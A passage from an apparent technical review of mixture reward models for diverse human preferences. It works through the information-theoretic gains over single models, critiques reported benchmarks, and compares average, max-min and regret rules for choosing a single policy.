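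Wang and colleagues tested whether the clusters reflected real disagreement, using responses that several people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The model's scores had separate peaks for 63% of the responses with both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of those whose ratings were at most one point apart. The peaks are therefore related to disagreement, but they don't reliably show whether people disagree about a particular response. The spread of the scores was more useful for deciding when to trust the model. Setting aside the 30% most uncertain decisions raised accuracy on a set of correctness tests by 2.8 points on average.

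### What a spread of scores leaves out

The components of a mixture link a person's views of different responses, whereas a separate distribution of scores for each response does not. Suppose half the people like response A and half like response B. If the same people like both, a system that offers both responses will satisfy only half the population, but if different people like each one, it will satisfy everyone. Learning that a user likes A should raise the predicted score for B in the first case and lower it in the second.

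Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, combine components with distributions, and the result partly loses this link. PRISM has several heads, each of which gives a response a mean $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $s_k$. In the first stage of training, each head compares the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ by its own standard:

$$P_k\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu_k(y_w)-\mu_k(y_l)}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\big(s_k(y_w)^2+s_k(y_l)^2\big)}}\right).$$

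Uncertainty pulls the prediction toward 0.5. A lead of 2 points gives a probability of 0.88 if both standard deviations are zero and 0.73 if both are 2. An uncertain head also learns less from the pair, which is meant to let heads specialize.

In the second stage, a router sets weights $\pi_k(x)$ from the prompt and, optionally, a description of what the user wants. The model then draws a head for each response separately:

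$$P(y_w\succ y_l)=\sum_{k}\sum_{l}\pi_k(x)\,\pi_l(x)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_k(y_w)-\mu_l(y_l)}{\sqrt{s_k(y_w)^2+s_l(y_l)^2}}\right).$$

One head may therefore score response A and another response B, as if different people had judged them. Zhou and colleagues argue that this lets several criteria explain a preference at once. But the first stage determines only score differences within each head, so scores from different heads may not be on the same scale. Suppose two equally weighted heads both score A 1 point above B, and each gives A a 0.98 probability of being preferred. Adding 5 points to all of the second head's scores does not change its own comparisons, but it lowers the combined probability for A to 0.74.

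The formula did not visibly reduce accuracy. PRISM averaged 83.2% on RPR and 79.1% on HelpSteer2, compared with 82.2% and 78.3% for *MiCRo*. RPR's test set has only 699 comparisons, so a one-point lead could easily be chance. Both models get their weights from the prompt and the description, so two users who send the same text get the same prediction, even if their past preferences differ.

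## When does a mixture predict better than a single model?

A mixture can improve most on a single reward model when groups answer differently and the system knows which group each person belongs to. If either condition fails, a single model may predict just as well. Designers who know roughly how the groups answer can calculate the largest possible gain without fitting a model.

### The largest possible gain

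Let $X$ be an answer and $Z$ the group of the person who gives it. Without knowing the group, the best possible prediction has an expected log-likelihood of $-H(X)$, where $H$ is entropy. With the group, the best possible value is $-H(X\mid Z)$, where $H(X\mid Z)$ is the average entropy within the groups. The gain is the difference,

$$I(X;Z)=H(X)-H(X\mid Z),$$

which is the mutual information between the group and the answer.

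Suppose two equally large groups choose option A with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their combined answers split 50:50, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats (the unit of entropy and log-likelihood with natural logarithms), while the entropy within each group is 0.325 nats. Knowing the group therefore raises the expected log-likelihood by 0.37 nats per answer. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6, the gain is only 0.006 nats, and a researcher would need about 1,450 test answers before it exceeded two standard errors.

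| Size of the two groups | Probability of choosing A | Gain in log-likelihood | Accuracy without the group | Accuracy with the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.37 | 50% | 90% |
| 90:10 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.15 | 82% | 90% |
| 99:1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.02 | 89% | 90% |
| 50:50 | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.06 | 75% | 75% |
| 50:50 | 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.006 | 65% | 65% |

In the last two rows, both groups prefer A, so knowing the group changes how confident the prediction should be but not which option to predict. A mixture can therefore have a better log-likelihood than a single model without being more accurate.

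The gain, averaged over everybody, also shrinks as one group becomes rare. But in the 90:10 row, members of the minority gain 1.24 nats per answer and members of the majority gain 0.025, so most of the total gain goes to the people whose answers the pooled prediction fits worst.

Real systems usually have only partial information about which group a person belongs to. In the earlier example of a 90:10 population with a clue that is right 80% of the time, knowing the group for certain would improve prediction by 0.21 nats, but the clue improves it by only 0.045 nats.

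A person's earlier answers can be a better clue to their group if the groups' preferences are far apart. If two groups of equal size choose a given response with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, one earlier answer to a similar question provides 0.22 of the possible 0.37 nats of gain, and three provide 0.33. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, one earlier answer provides about 0.00006 nats, or 1% of a possible gain that is already tiny. When groups answer similarly, there is little to gain from separating them, and it is also hard to tell who belongs to which.

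### Predicting anonymous answers

When the system knows nothing about the person, a mixture predicts better than a single model only where the pooled choices deviate from the Bradley–Terry pattern. For pairwise comparisons, this gain is usually small. It was 0.008 nats per comparison in the earlier three-option example and less than 0.0001 for the two opposite components in the shelf example.

A mixture can improve more on a single model when the data are rankings, because each ranking contains several choices by the same person. The table shows the best possible log-likelihoods for rankings of the three shelves.

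| Predictor | Log-likelihood per ranking |
|---|---|
| Best single Plackett–Luce model | −1.773 |
| True mixture, component unknown | −1.713 |
| True mixture, component known | −1.361 |

Without any information about the person, the mixture gains 0.06 nats per ranking over the single model, because it can make two opposite rankings the most likely ones. Knowing the person's component adds a further gain almost six times as large.

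### Robot movements ranked by real people

Myers and colleagues compared a two-component mixture with a single reward function on data from their user studies. For each participant or pair of participants, both methods learned from the same 15 randomly chosen queries and predicted ten other rankings.

| Task | Single reward function | Mixture | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon lander, 24 participants | −8.23 | −5.91 | below 0.001 |
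| Banana task, 13 pairs of participants | −5.21 | −4.70 | 0.11 |

The moon lander result is less decisive than it looks because the single reward function did much worse than a uniform guess at the order of six trajectories, which scores −6.58.

The reason is probably that Myers and colleagues built this baseline by adding up the features of the top trajectory in each ranking and scaling the sum to a length of 1, rather than by fitting a Plackett–Luce model. This method ignores the order of the other five trajectories and cannot make the predictions less confident when the answers conflict. Some of the lander's features are large (the paper's sample trajectory has values of 5.4 and 3.7), so weights of length 1 can still put one trajectory several points ahead of another. The baseline can then make confident predictions that are wrong, which log-likelihood penalizes heavily. A single model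 with all its weights at zero would have trailed the mixture by 0.67 nats instead of 2.32.

In the banana task, both methods predicted better than guessing, and the mixture's lead of 0.51 nats could be due to chance. The study had only 13 pairs of people, which may be too few to detect a real difference. The mixture also could not improve much on a single model for any pair whose members liked the same shelf.

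In the earlier simulation with five experts, the one-component model did significantly worse than the larger ones. This was a fairer test because Myers and colleagues fitted all the models by the same method. However, they drew each expert's weights independently, so the experts probably had less in common than real users of the same robot would.

### Rating criteria in place of people

*MiCRo* compares a single reward model with two mixtures, one with fixed weights and one with the router described earlier. The scores below are accuracies averaged over the rating criteria. The last row uses preference-700K, a large collection of comparisons from several sources.

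| Training data | Test data | Single model | Fixed weights | With router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 0.763 | 0.760 | 0.783 |
| RPR | RPR | 0.659 | 0.784 | 0.822 |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 0.775 | 0.784 | 0.813 |
| preference-700K | RPR | 0.800 | 0.790 | 0.811 |

The mixture with fixed weights does slightly worse than the single model in the first and last rows. Its one large gain, from 0.659 to 0.784 on RPR, is doubtful. The version trained on RPR has exactly the same reported accuracy as the version trained on HelpSteer2 on all nine criteria. Two models trained on different data are very unlikely to match this exactly, so the 0.784 probably belongs to the HelpSteer2 version. If so, the right comparison is with the single model trained on HelpSteer2, and the gain is only 0.009.

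The router's gains are more consistent, but their size depends heavily on the training data. The router leads the single model by 0.16 when both are trained on RPR, by 0.04 on HelpSteer2, and by 0.01 on preference-700K. Because RPR's test set is small, the 0.01 lead could easily be due to chance.

Much of the 0.16 lead comes from a weak baseline. Single models that weren't trained on RPR's data did much better on its test set than the one that was. This is probably because the researchers removed every training pair on which all the criteria agreed, which left the single model with contradictory labels and without the pairs that would have shown what the criteria have in common. Removing those pairs is a reasonable way to study disagreement, but ordinary preference data also contain plenty of agreement.

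The mixture also has two advantages over the single model: it has several components, and its router was trained on descriptions of what the user wants, while the single model's training included none. A single reward model can also take a description in its prompt, and it might then score a joke highly for one request and poorly for another. Without a single model given these descriptions as a baseline, the results do not show how much of the gain comes from having several components and how much from the extra information.

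*MiCRo* provides better evidence that training a mixture makes its components specialize. It compares the mixture with an ensemble that has the same number of heads, each trained to fit all the labels. When the best head is chosen for each criterion on RPR, average accuracy is 0.763 for the ensemble and 0.921 for the mixture. Choosing heads on the test data inflates both figures, but both models have the same number of heads to choose from, so the difference is still informative.

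The remaining difficulty is choosing the right component for a new request. HyRe, an earlier method, sets the weights using a few labeled examples of the preference being predicted. With 16 examples per criterion, it raised the accuracy of the same heads on RPR to 0.897, compared with 0.822 for the router. On HelpSteer2, it made almost no difference (0.788 against 0.783), perhaps because even the best heads there reach only 0.811.

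### Longer rankings and a possible leak

Li and colleagues report much larger gains for MoPLEx, their mixture of Plackett–Luce models. They tested it on the pairwise comparisons in Persona and on rankings of four responses from UltraFeedback, keeping only the UltraFeedback cases where the four rating criteria give different rankings. The table shows the share of pairs that each method ordered correctly. LiPO extends DPO to learn from whole rankings.

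| Method | UltraFeedback | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, single model | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| LiPO, single model | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| Three mixtures of Bradley–Terry models | 57.7–60.6% | 49.6–53.2% |
| MoPLEx without the mixture | 65.5% | – |
| MoPLEx | 75.0% | 76.4% |

The Bradley–Terry mixtures have no clear advantage over single models. On UltraFeedback, all three score below LiPO, so learning from whole rankings seems to have helped more than adding components. On Persona, all three score below DPO. They had to learn 12 components from 1,905 comparisons, or about 159 per profile. The small test set gives DPO's score a standard error of about 3 points, so the true gap between DPO and the weakest mixtures may be much smaller than the gap in the table.

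MoPLEx leads DPO by 16.8 points on UltraFeedback. When Li and colleagues replace the mixture with a single Plackett–Luce model, the lead falls to 7.3 points, which come from other features of the method, such as using whole rankings and adding generated responses. Using the mixture adds the other 9.5 points, but this gain also depends on how the test assigns rankings to components.

As described earlier, the test appears to use each ranking to choose which component predicts it. Components that have learned nothing can therefore get a high score. Suppose four components each rank the four responses at random, and the tester picks whichever comes closest to the ranking in the test data. On average, the chosen component will order 75% of the pairs correctly, which is also MoPLEx's score. With 12 random components and a single comparison, as in Persona, at least one component will nearly always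 give the right answer.

MoPLEx may still have learned something. Choosing a component after the fact helps only if the components disagree, and MoPLEx's score on Persona is far below what 12 random components would achieve. The score also depends on how many generated responses are added to each comparison. Adding ten gave an accuracy of 59.6%, close to DPO's, while adding 24 gave 76.4%. The components must have changed with the number of responses, but we can't tell from these numbers whether they became better at predicting new answers or just more varied.

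Li and colleagues also had the trained models write responses to new prompts. They used a reward model trained on the true rankings for each criterion to compare these responses with the top-ranked ones in UltraFeedback. MoPLEx's responses won 58% of the time, 7% better than the single models and 4.3% better than the Bradley–Terry mixtures. This suggests a real but smaller benefit, although the system still needs a way to choose the right component for a given person.

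### Simulated people with known groups

A test with simulated people can include a model trained on the true groups, which shows how much improvement is possible. Chidambaram and colleagues ran two such tests of EM-DPO.

One test used opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, and the simulated users answered with the same probabilities as people in their country. For example, a simulated Mexican user has an 84% probability of supporting the use of the army against drug traffickers. The other was the personality test described earlier, in which two of the three personalities are exact opposites. The table shows averages of the published accuracies, weighted by group size.

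| Method | Opinion polls | Personalities |
|---|---|---|
| Single model (DPO) | 73.9% | 58.0% |
| EM-DPO with pairs | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| EM-DPO with three-way choices | – | 60.4% |
| Separate models for the true groups | 74.8% | 74.4% |

In the polls, even separate models for the true countries are only 0.9 points more accurate than the single model. With 32 answers per user, an algorithm can probably work out where someone is from, but knowing the country doesn't help much to predict which of two answers they will choose. This is probably because most people in several countries prefer the same answer, as in the rows of the first table where both groups prefer A.

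The change in accuracy varied around the average by country. Accuracy rose for Britain, the smallest group, from 68.1% with the single model to 71.0% with EM-DPO, but fell for Indonesia from 73.2% to 71.5%. Chidambaram and colleagues emphasize the average gap in implied reward between chosen and rejected answers. EM-DPO had a larger gap than even the models for the true countries, which they take as a sign that it found structure within countries. But a model can also widen the gap by becoming more confident, and there is little sign in the accuracies that EM-DPO predicts better.

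In the personality test, by contrast, knowing the group would improve accuracy by about 16 points, although some of that gain comes from the additional data used to train the models for the true groups. EM-DPO gains nothing from pairs and 2.4 points from three-way choices, because one answer per person is too little to find the groups. On the personality that has no opposite, the single model is 66.6% accurate, slightly better than either version of EM-DPO. The other two personalities are opposites and equally common, so their answers cancel out and the single model learns the preferences of this one.

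Chidambaram and colleagues scored each group with whichever policy suited it best, which makes these results somewhat favorable to EM-DPO. Even so, the mixture barely improved on a single model overall in two of the three comparisons.

### More flexible single models

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a robotics reward model on labels from up to 100 real crowdworkers. The model has four small networks, called experts, that each score a robot trajectory, and a router that weights the experts according to the trajectory. The paper compares how well simulated robots perform when trained with this model and with an otherwise identical model that has one expert.

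| Tasks | Annotators | One expert | Four experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six walking and running tasks | 100 | 77.4 | 83.5 |
| Two mazes | 100 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Five robot-arm tasks (success rate) | 10 | 73.4% | 74.6% |

(The paper prints an average of 84.3 for the four experts on the walking and running tasks, but its six scores average 83.5.)

Yuan and colleagues also varied the number of annotators on the walking and running tasks while keeping the number of labels the same. With ten annotators, the model with one expert and the model with four performed about equally well. With 100, the one-expert model did much worse, while the four-expert model did about as well as before. Yuan and colleagues conclude that different experts learn the criteria of different annotators.

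However, this is not a mixture over people. It averages the experts' rewards:

$$r(\xi)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(\xi)\,r_k(\xi),$$

where $g_k(\xi)$ is the weight of expert $k$ for trajectory $\xi$. Each trajectory therefore gets one score, which is the same for everyone. If one annotator prefers a fast robot and another prefers a slow one, the model still has to put one ahead of the other. By the definitions used here, it is a single reward model with a more flexible form.

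Another experiment suggests that using several experts helps for reasons other than disagreement between people. When Yuan and colleagues flipped labels at random, each additional 10% of flipped labels lowered the single expert's score by about 6.8 points and the four experts' score by about 3.4 points. Because the flips were random, they contained no groups for the experts to fit. The advantage may come partly from having more parameters, or from averaging out the errors of several experts. Yuan and colleagues did not test a single expert as large as the four combined, which would help separate these explanations.

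Older evidence suggests that size alone can help. In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2024) trained single reward models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters on data with diverse preferences. The larger models handled the diversity better when they had enough data, while the smaller ones handled it poorly. The largest of these models is small by current standards.

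Whether a mixture predicts better depends partly on the kind of diversity in the data. Zeng and colleagues combined datasets about summaries, questions answered with web searches, helpfulness, harmlessness and general conversation. The prompts often show which kind of preference applies, so a large enough single model can learn to reward caution for a dangerous request and detail for a harmless one. But a single model of any size can't predict that two people will give opposite answers when they compare the same two responses to the same prompt.

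*PersonaFeedback* (2025) is a benchmark of 8,298 human-labeled cases that tests whether models can choose a suitable response for a particular user. It gives them an explicit description of the user, so they don't have to work out what the user is like. Larger language models had an advantage, but the task was difficult for reward models. So even when a system has a description of the user, its reward model may not use it well.

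### How much data a mixture needs

A mixture has more parameters to estimate than a single model, and the errors in those estimates reduce its gain. With plenty of data, each parameter fitted by maximum likelihood lowers the expected held-out log-likelihood by about $1/(2n)$ per answer, where $n$ is the number of training answers. If there are $M$ groups and $d$ features, separate linear models have $(M-1)d$ more weights than a single model does. They predict better on average if

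$$I(X;Z)>\frac{(M-1)\,d}{2n}.$$

With two groups and the moon lander's eight features, separate models are justified after roughly 11 comparisons if the gain is 0.37 nats, but only after about 730 if it is 0.006 nats. Groups are therefore worth separating even when data are scarce if their preferences are very different, but may never be worth separating if their preferences are similar. The formula is only approximate for small samples, and it assumes that the designers know everyone's group. A mixture that has to infer the groups needs more data.

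This formula does not apply directly to language models, because they have far too many parameters and their training keeps most of those parameters from fitting noise. Still, the results on Persona are consistent with it. Bradley–Terry mixtures with about 159 comparisons per profile did no better than one model trained on all the data.

Learning a small group's preferences takes a larger dataset, but the group may also gain more from a mixture. In the 90:10 row of the first table, 1,000 training answers include about 100 from the minority. Fitting eight weights to those 100 answers adds about 0.04 nats of loss per prediction, much less than the minority's gain of 1.24. Predictions for the majority would barely change. Whether the mixture is worthwhile then depends more on how much the designers care about the minority than on the average score.

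The amount of data from each person matters as well as the total. Several answers from each person, or longer rankings, make the components easier to recover. They also help the system choose between components, and even one or two earlier answers can help with that choice if the groups have very different preferences.

A description of the user or the request can also help, as the router's results suggest, but a fair comparison would give a single model the same description. The language-model tests above do not settle how well either approach works for real people, because the groups in HelpSteer2, RPR and UltraFeedback are rating criteria, and the users in Persona and the EM-DPO experiments are simulated. The robot studies used real people, but the learning algorithms did not use the annotators' identities. A more direct test would collect many answers from each of several hundred real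 annotators, give both models some of each person's answers, and compare how well they predict the rest.

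## How is a fitted mixture used to decide what a system does?

With a single reward model, a system can choose the outcome with the highest score. The components of a mixture may score different outcomes highest, so the designer needs a rule for turning several scores into one decision. The choice of rule can matter as much as the fit.

### Four rules

Suppose a mixture has two components, which describe 60% and 40% of users, and the system can take action A, B or C. A group's regret is the best reward it could have had minus the reward it gets.

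| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for group 1 (60%) | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Reward for group 2 (40%) | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Weighted average | 6.0 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Lowest reward | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Largest regret | 3 | 6 | 2 |

If the system knows each user's group, it can use that group's component to choose an action, which gives A for group 1 and B for group 2. If it has to take the same action for everyone, the choice depends on the rule. Maximizing the weighted average leads to A, maximizing the worst-off group's reward (max-min) leads to B, and minimizing the largest regret leads to C.

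Often the system has only a rough idea of which group the user belongs to. It can then weight the groups' rewards using the probability $q$ that the user is in group 1, much as *MiCRo*'s router adjusts its weights to a request. B has the highest expected reward when $q$ is below 0.2, C when it is between 0.2 and 0.5, and A when it is above 0.5.

### The case for the average

Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy should maximize the average reward. Adding 10 to all of group 2's rewards would fit its choices equally well, but each action's lowest reward in the table would become 10 for A, 4 for B and 8 for C. Max-min would then switch from B to A, although nobody's preferences had changed. The weighted average would rise by 4 for every action and still favor A.

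Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this point for rules that score an outcome using only the groups' rewards for that outcome. Under weak conditions, such a rule gives the same ranking for every set of rewards consistent with the data only if it is a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, plus a constant, which excludes max-min. They then choose weights that count everyone equally, because unequal weights would need a strong justification.

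The theorem doesn't exclude the regret rule, because regret compares an outcome with the group's best outcome, and any constant added to the group's rewards cancels. The theorem is a good argument against applying max-min to raw rewards, but it doesn't show that the average is the only coherent choice.

*The Sign Estimator* cites Harsanyi's 1955 theorem to justify adding up people's utilities. The theorem assumes that individuals and society both follow the standard axioms for choosing between lotteries, that society treats people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two prospects when all individuals are. Under these assumptions, society must maximize the sum of utilities. The paper notes that its utilities apply to definite outcomes, not lotteries. This matters because Harsanyi's utilities reflect the risks people would accept, while Bradley–Terry rewards reflect how consistently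 they choose.

An average also needs the groups' rewards to be on comparable scales. If group 2's rewards were twice as large, the averages would be 6.0 for A, 4.8 for B and 6.4 for C, so the rule would choose C. Under Bradley–Terry, people who answer carefully get larger fitted rewards than people who care just as much but click carelessly, so an average would give the careful group more influence.

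Even with comparable scales, choosing by the average can neglect a minority. Moving from A to C lowers group 1's score by 2 points and raises group 2's by 2, so A has the higher average whenever group 1 is larger, even though A is group 2's worst outcome. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of rule is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

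A designer who wants the average reward needs something like a mixture, because they cannot infer that average from anonymous comparisons. Shirali and colleagues suggest training a reward model for each type of user, averaging the models' scores, and using the result to relabel the comparisons for ordinary DPO. This works if the designer can learn each type's rewards from the data, but it takes extra training and memory for every type.

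### The case for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues take max-min from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which tells society to maximize the lowest utility anyone has. Their aim is a single model that respects different preferences without favoring the larger group. In MaxMin-RLHF, the policy $\pi$ solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

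where the last term is a penalty for moving away from the original language model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally common types of user judge summaries. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second has the reverse preferences, and the third values only the medium summary, at 1. The average value is 1.33 for long and short summaries and 1 for medium ones, so maximizing the average selects a long or short summary. Max-min selects the medium summary because it is the only one that every type values above 0, though Shirali and colleagues regard this choice as promoting mediocrity.

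Max-min can greatly reduce average utility. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the loss from a policy as the best achievable average utility divided by the policy's average utility. In the table of actions, this ratio is 6.0/3.6, or 1.67, for B, the max-min choice.

Max-min can also give one component complete control. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) points out that if one reward function is below all the others for every response, the best policy depends largely on that function. Suppose the mixture also has a third component, with a weight of 1%, fitted to a few careless answers. If this component gives A, B and C rewards of −1, −3 and −2, max-min switches from B to A, while the weighted average hardly changes.

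A small group's rewards are also hard to estimate. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated one of the MaxMin-RLHF experiments and found that the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before it did roughly as well as the majority. In their own film-review test, max-min with separate reward models gave the minority a score of 0.673 at a 20% share, while a max-min policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808. Both used the max-min rule, so the gap probably came mainly from the estimated rewards.

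Putting the rewards on a common scale solves part of the problem. Wang and colleagues subtract a baseline from each reward function, which removes arbitrary constants. The regret rule also removes them, but adding an action can change the rule's choice even when the new action isn't chosen. Suppose a new action, D, is worth 0 to group 1 and 9 to group 2. The largest regrets become 9 for A, 6 for B, 7 for C and 10 for D, so the rule switches from C to B.

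*APPA* (2026) combines two of the rules. It argues that averages can hide a badly served group, while max-min leaves out every other group's rewards and may stop making progress once the worst-off group improves. Its method gives extra weight to groups with low rewards until an index of equality reaches 0.99, then uses a plain average. The index is also 1 when all groups are equally badly served, so equality alone is not enough.

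### How the resulting policies performed

After clustering the simulated annotators in their three datasets, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a MaxMin-RLHF policy for each dataset, starting from Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They then used GPT-4 to compare the policy's responses to 50 prompts with the original model's, judging them by each group's preferences. The table shows how often the trained policy won. The ratios give the relative sizes of groups A and B in the data for the single reward models.

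| Dataset and group | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, group A | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| P1, group B | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| P2, group A | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| P2, group B | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| P3, group A | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| P3, group B | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

Group B did 10 to 15 points better with MaxMin-RLHF than with the 10:1 policy. But MaxMin-RLHF was trained on data from equal numbers of annotators in each group, so the 1:1 policy is the fairer comparison. Its lead over that policy is 8 points for group B on P1 and 3 points or less in the other comparisons. MaxMin-RLHF is ahead of the 1:1 policy in all six comparisons, but no single lead is reliable because each win rate is based on 50 prompts and has a standard error of about 7 points.

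These results also don't show whether max-min itself helped, because Chakraborty and colleagues did not train a policy on the average of the same two reward models. Such a policy might have done just as well.

Wang and colleagues ran a closer test, comparing MaxMin-RLHF with Reward Soups, which blends three specialized language models with equal weights. The test used helpfulness, harmlessness and humor in place of groups of people. The table shows each method's lowest win rate against the original model across these three criteria.

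| Method | Weak penalty ($\beta=0.1$) | Strong penalty ($\beta=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Soups | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% |

MaxMin-RLHF did no better than the equal blend on the measure that max-min is meant to improve. The max-min rule may not be the cause, because MaxMin-RLHF used ready-made reward models, while the specialized models learned directly from comparisons. MPO also has a max-min objective, but it normalizes the rewards and does no further reinforcement learning. It combines the specialized policies $\pi_k$ into one proportional to $\prod_k \pi_k(y\mid x)^{\lambda_k}$ and searches for the weights $\lambda_k$. With the weak penalty, the weight on humor fell to about zero, apparently because the harmlessness policy was already humorous enough.

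For the regret rule, Chidambaram and colleagues repeatedly train one policy with DPO, giving more weight to the groups with the most regret. On the opinion polls, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO and 3.54 for sampling equally from the groups' separate policies. On the personality data, the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26, in the same order. However, they calculated regret from the rewards implied by the fitted policies. The personality results also list four groups, although the simulation had three personalities. The algorithm therefore reduced regret for the groups it had found, which may not match the real groups.

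### Why better prediction may not give a better policy

Optimizing a policy pushes it toward the outcome with the highest score, so mistakes at the top of the ranking matter most. Suppose a reward model ranks ten responses perfectly except that it puts the worst one first. It orders 80% of the 45 pairs correctly, but a policy that maximizes its score will produce the worst response. A reward model that puts the best response first and ranks the other nine at random would lead the policy to the best response, even though it orders only about 60% of the pairs correctly.

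Ma and colleagues use the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, measured this gap for methods that adapt rewards to individual users. They kept the language model fixed and added the user's reward to the language model's score for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A reward model trained to compare complete responses may be poor at scoring next tokens.

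On a dataset of summaries, one method's reward model was 77% accurate, but the combined score ranked the right response higher only 50% to 55% of the time, compared with 62% to 65% for the language model alone. Across methods, the rank correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the combined score's accuracy was 0.08 to 0.31, where 1 would mean both put the methods in the same order and 0 would mean no relation.

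They also asked models to write titles for researchers' abstracts and compared them with the researchers' own titles. Reward models whose accuracies differed by 20 points led to almost identical word-overlap scores, 45.9 to 46.0. Putting relevant examples of the researcher's earlier titles in the prompt scored higher, at 48.9. This is a weak test of personal taste, because the wrong title in each training pair came from a different paper, and a reward model could reject it just by matching the topic. But it shows that a large gain in accuracy can leave the output almost unchanged.

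### What one policy for everyone loses

In the table of actions, using each group's own component to choose its action gives an average reward of 7.2, while the best single action gives 6.0. The whole difference comes from group 2, which gets 3 instead of 0. If both groups had the same favorite action, a single policy would give the same average reward as separate ones.

Separate policies have drawbacks too. Rezk and colleagues think it is infeasible to train one for each user at scale. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that a reward model trained on one user's limited feedback may overfit, exaggerate extreme preferences and be easier for a policy to exploit. It suggests combining personal rewards with a shared safety model that filters the output. Shirali and colleagues think a universal policy may be preferable where shared standards of truth or safety matter more than individual taste.

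Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, propose a middle way in which one model offers $k$ responses and the user picks one. They prove that a suitable policy can guarantee a win rate of $k/(k+1)$ against any policy that gives a single response, and that no method can guarantee a higher rate in general. A win means the user likes at least one of the $k$ responses at least as much as the other policy's response. The guarantee is 50% with one response, 75% with three and 90% with nine.

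The responses have to be different enough for this to work. In the example, offering both A and B would give everyone their favorite. But training on human preferences can push a policy toward the majority's favorite, A, and offering A twice doesn't help group 2.
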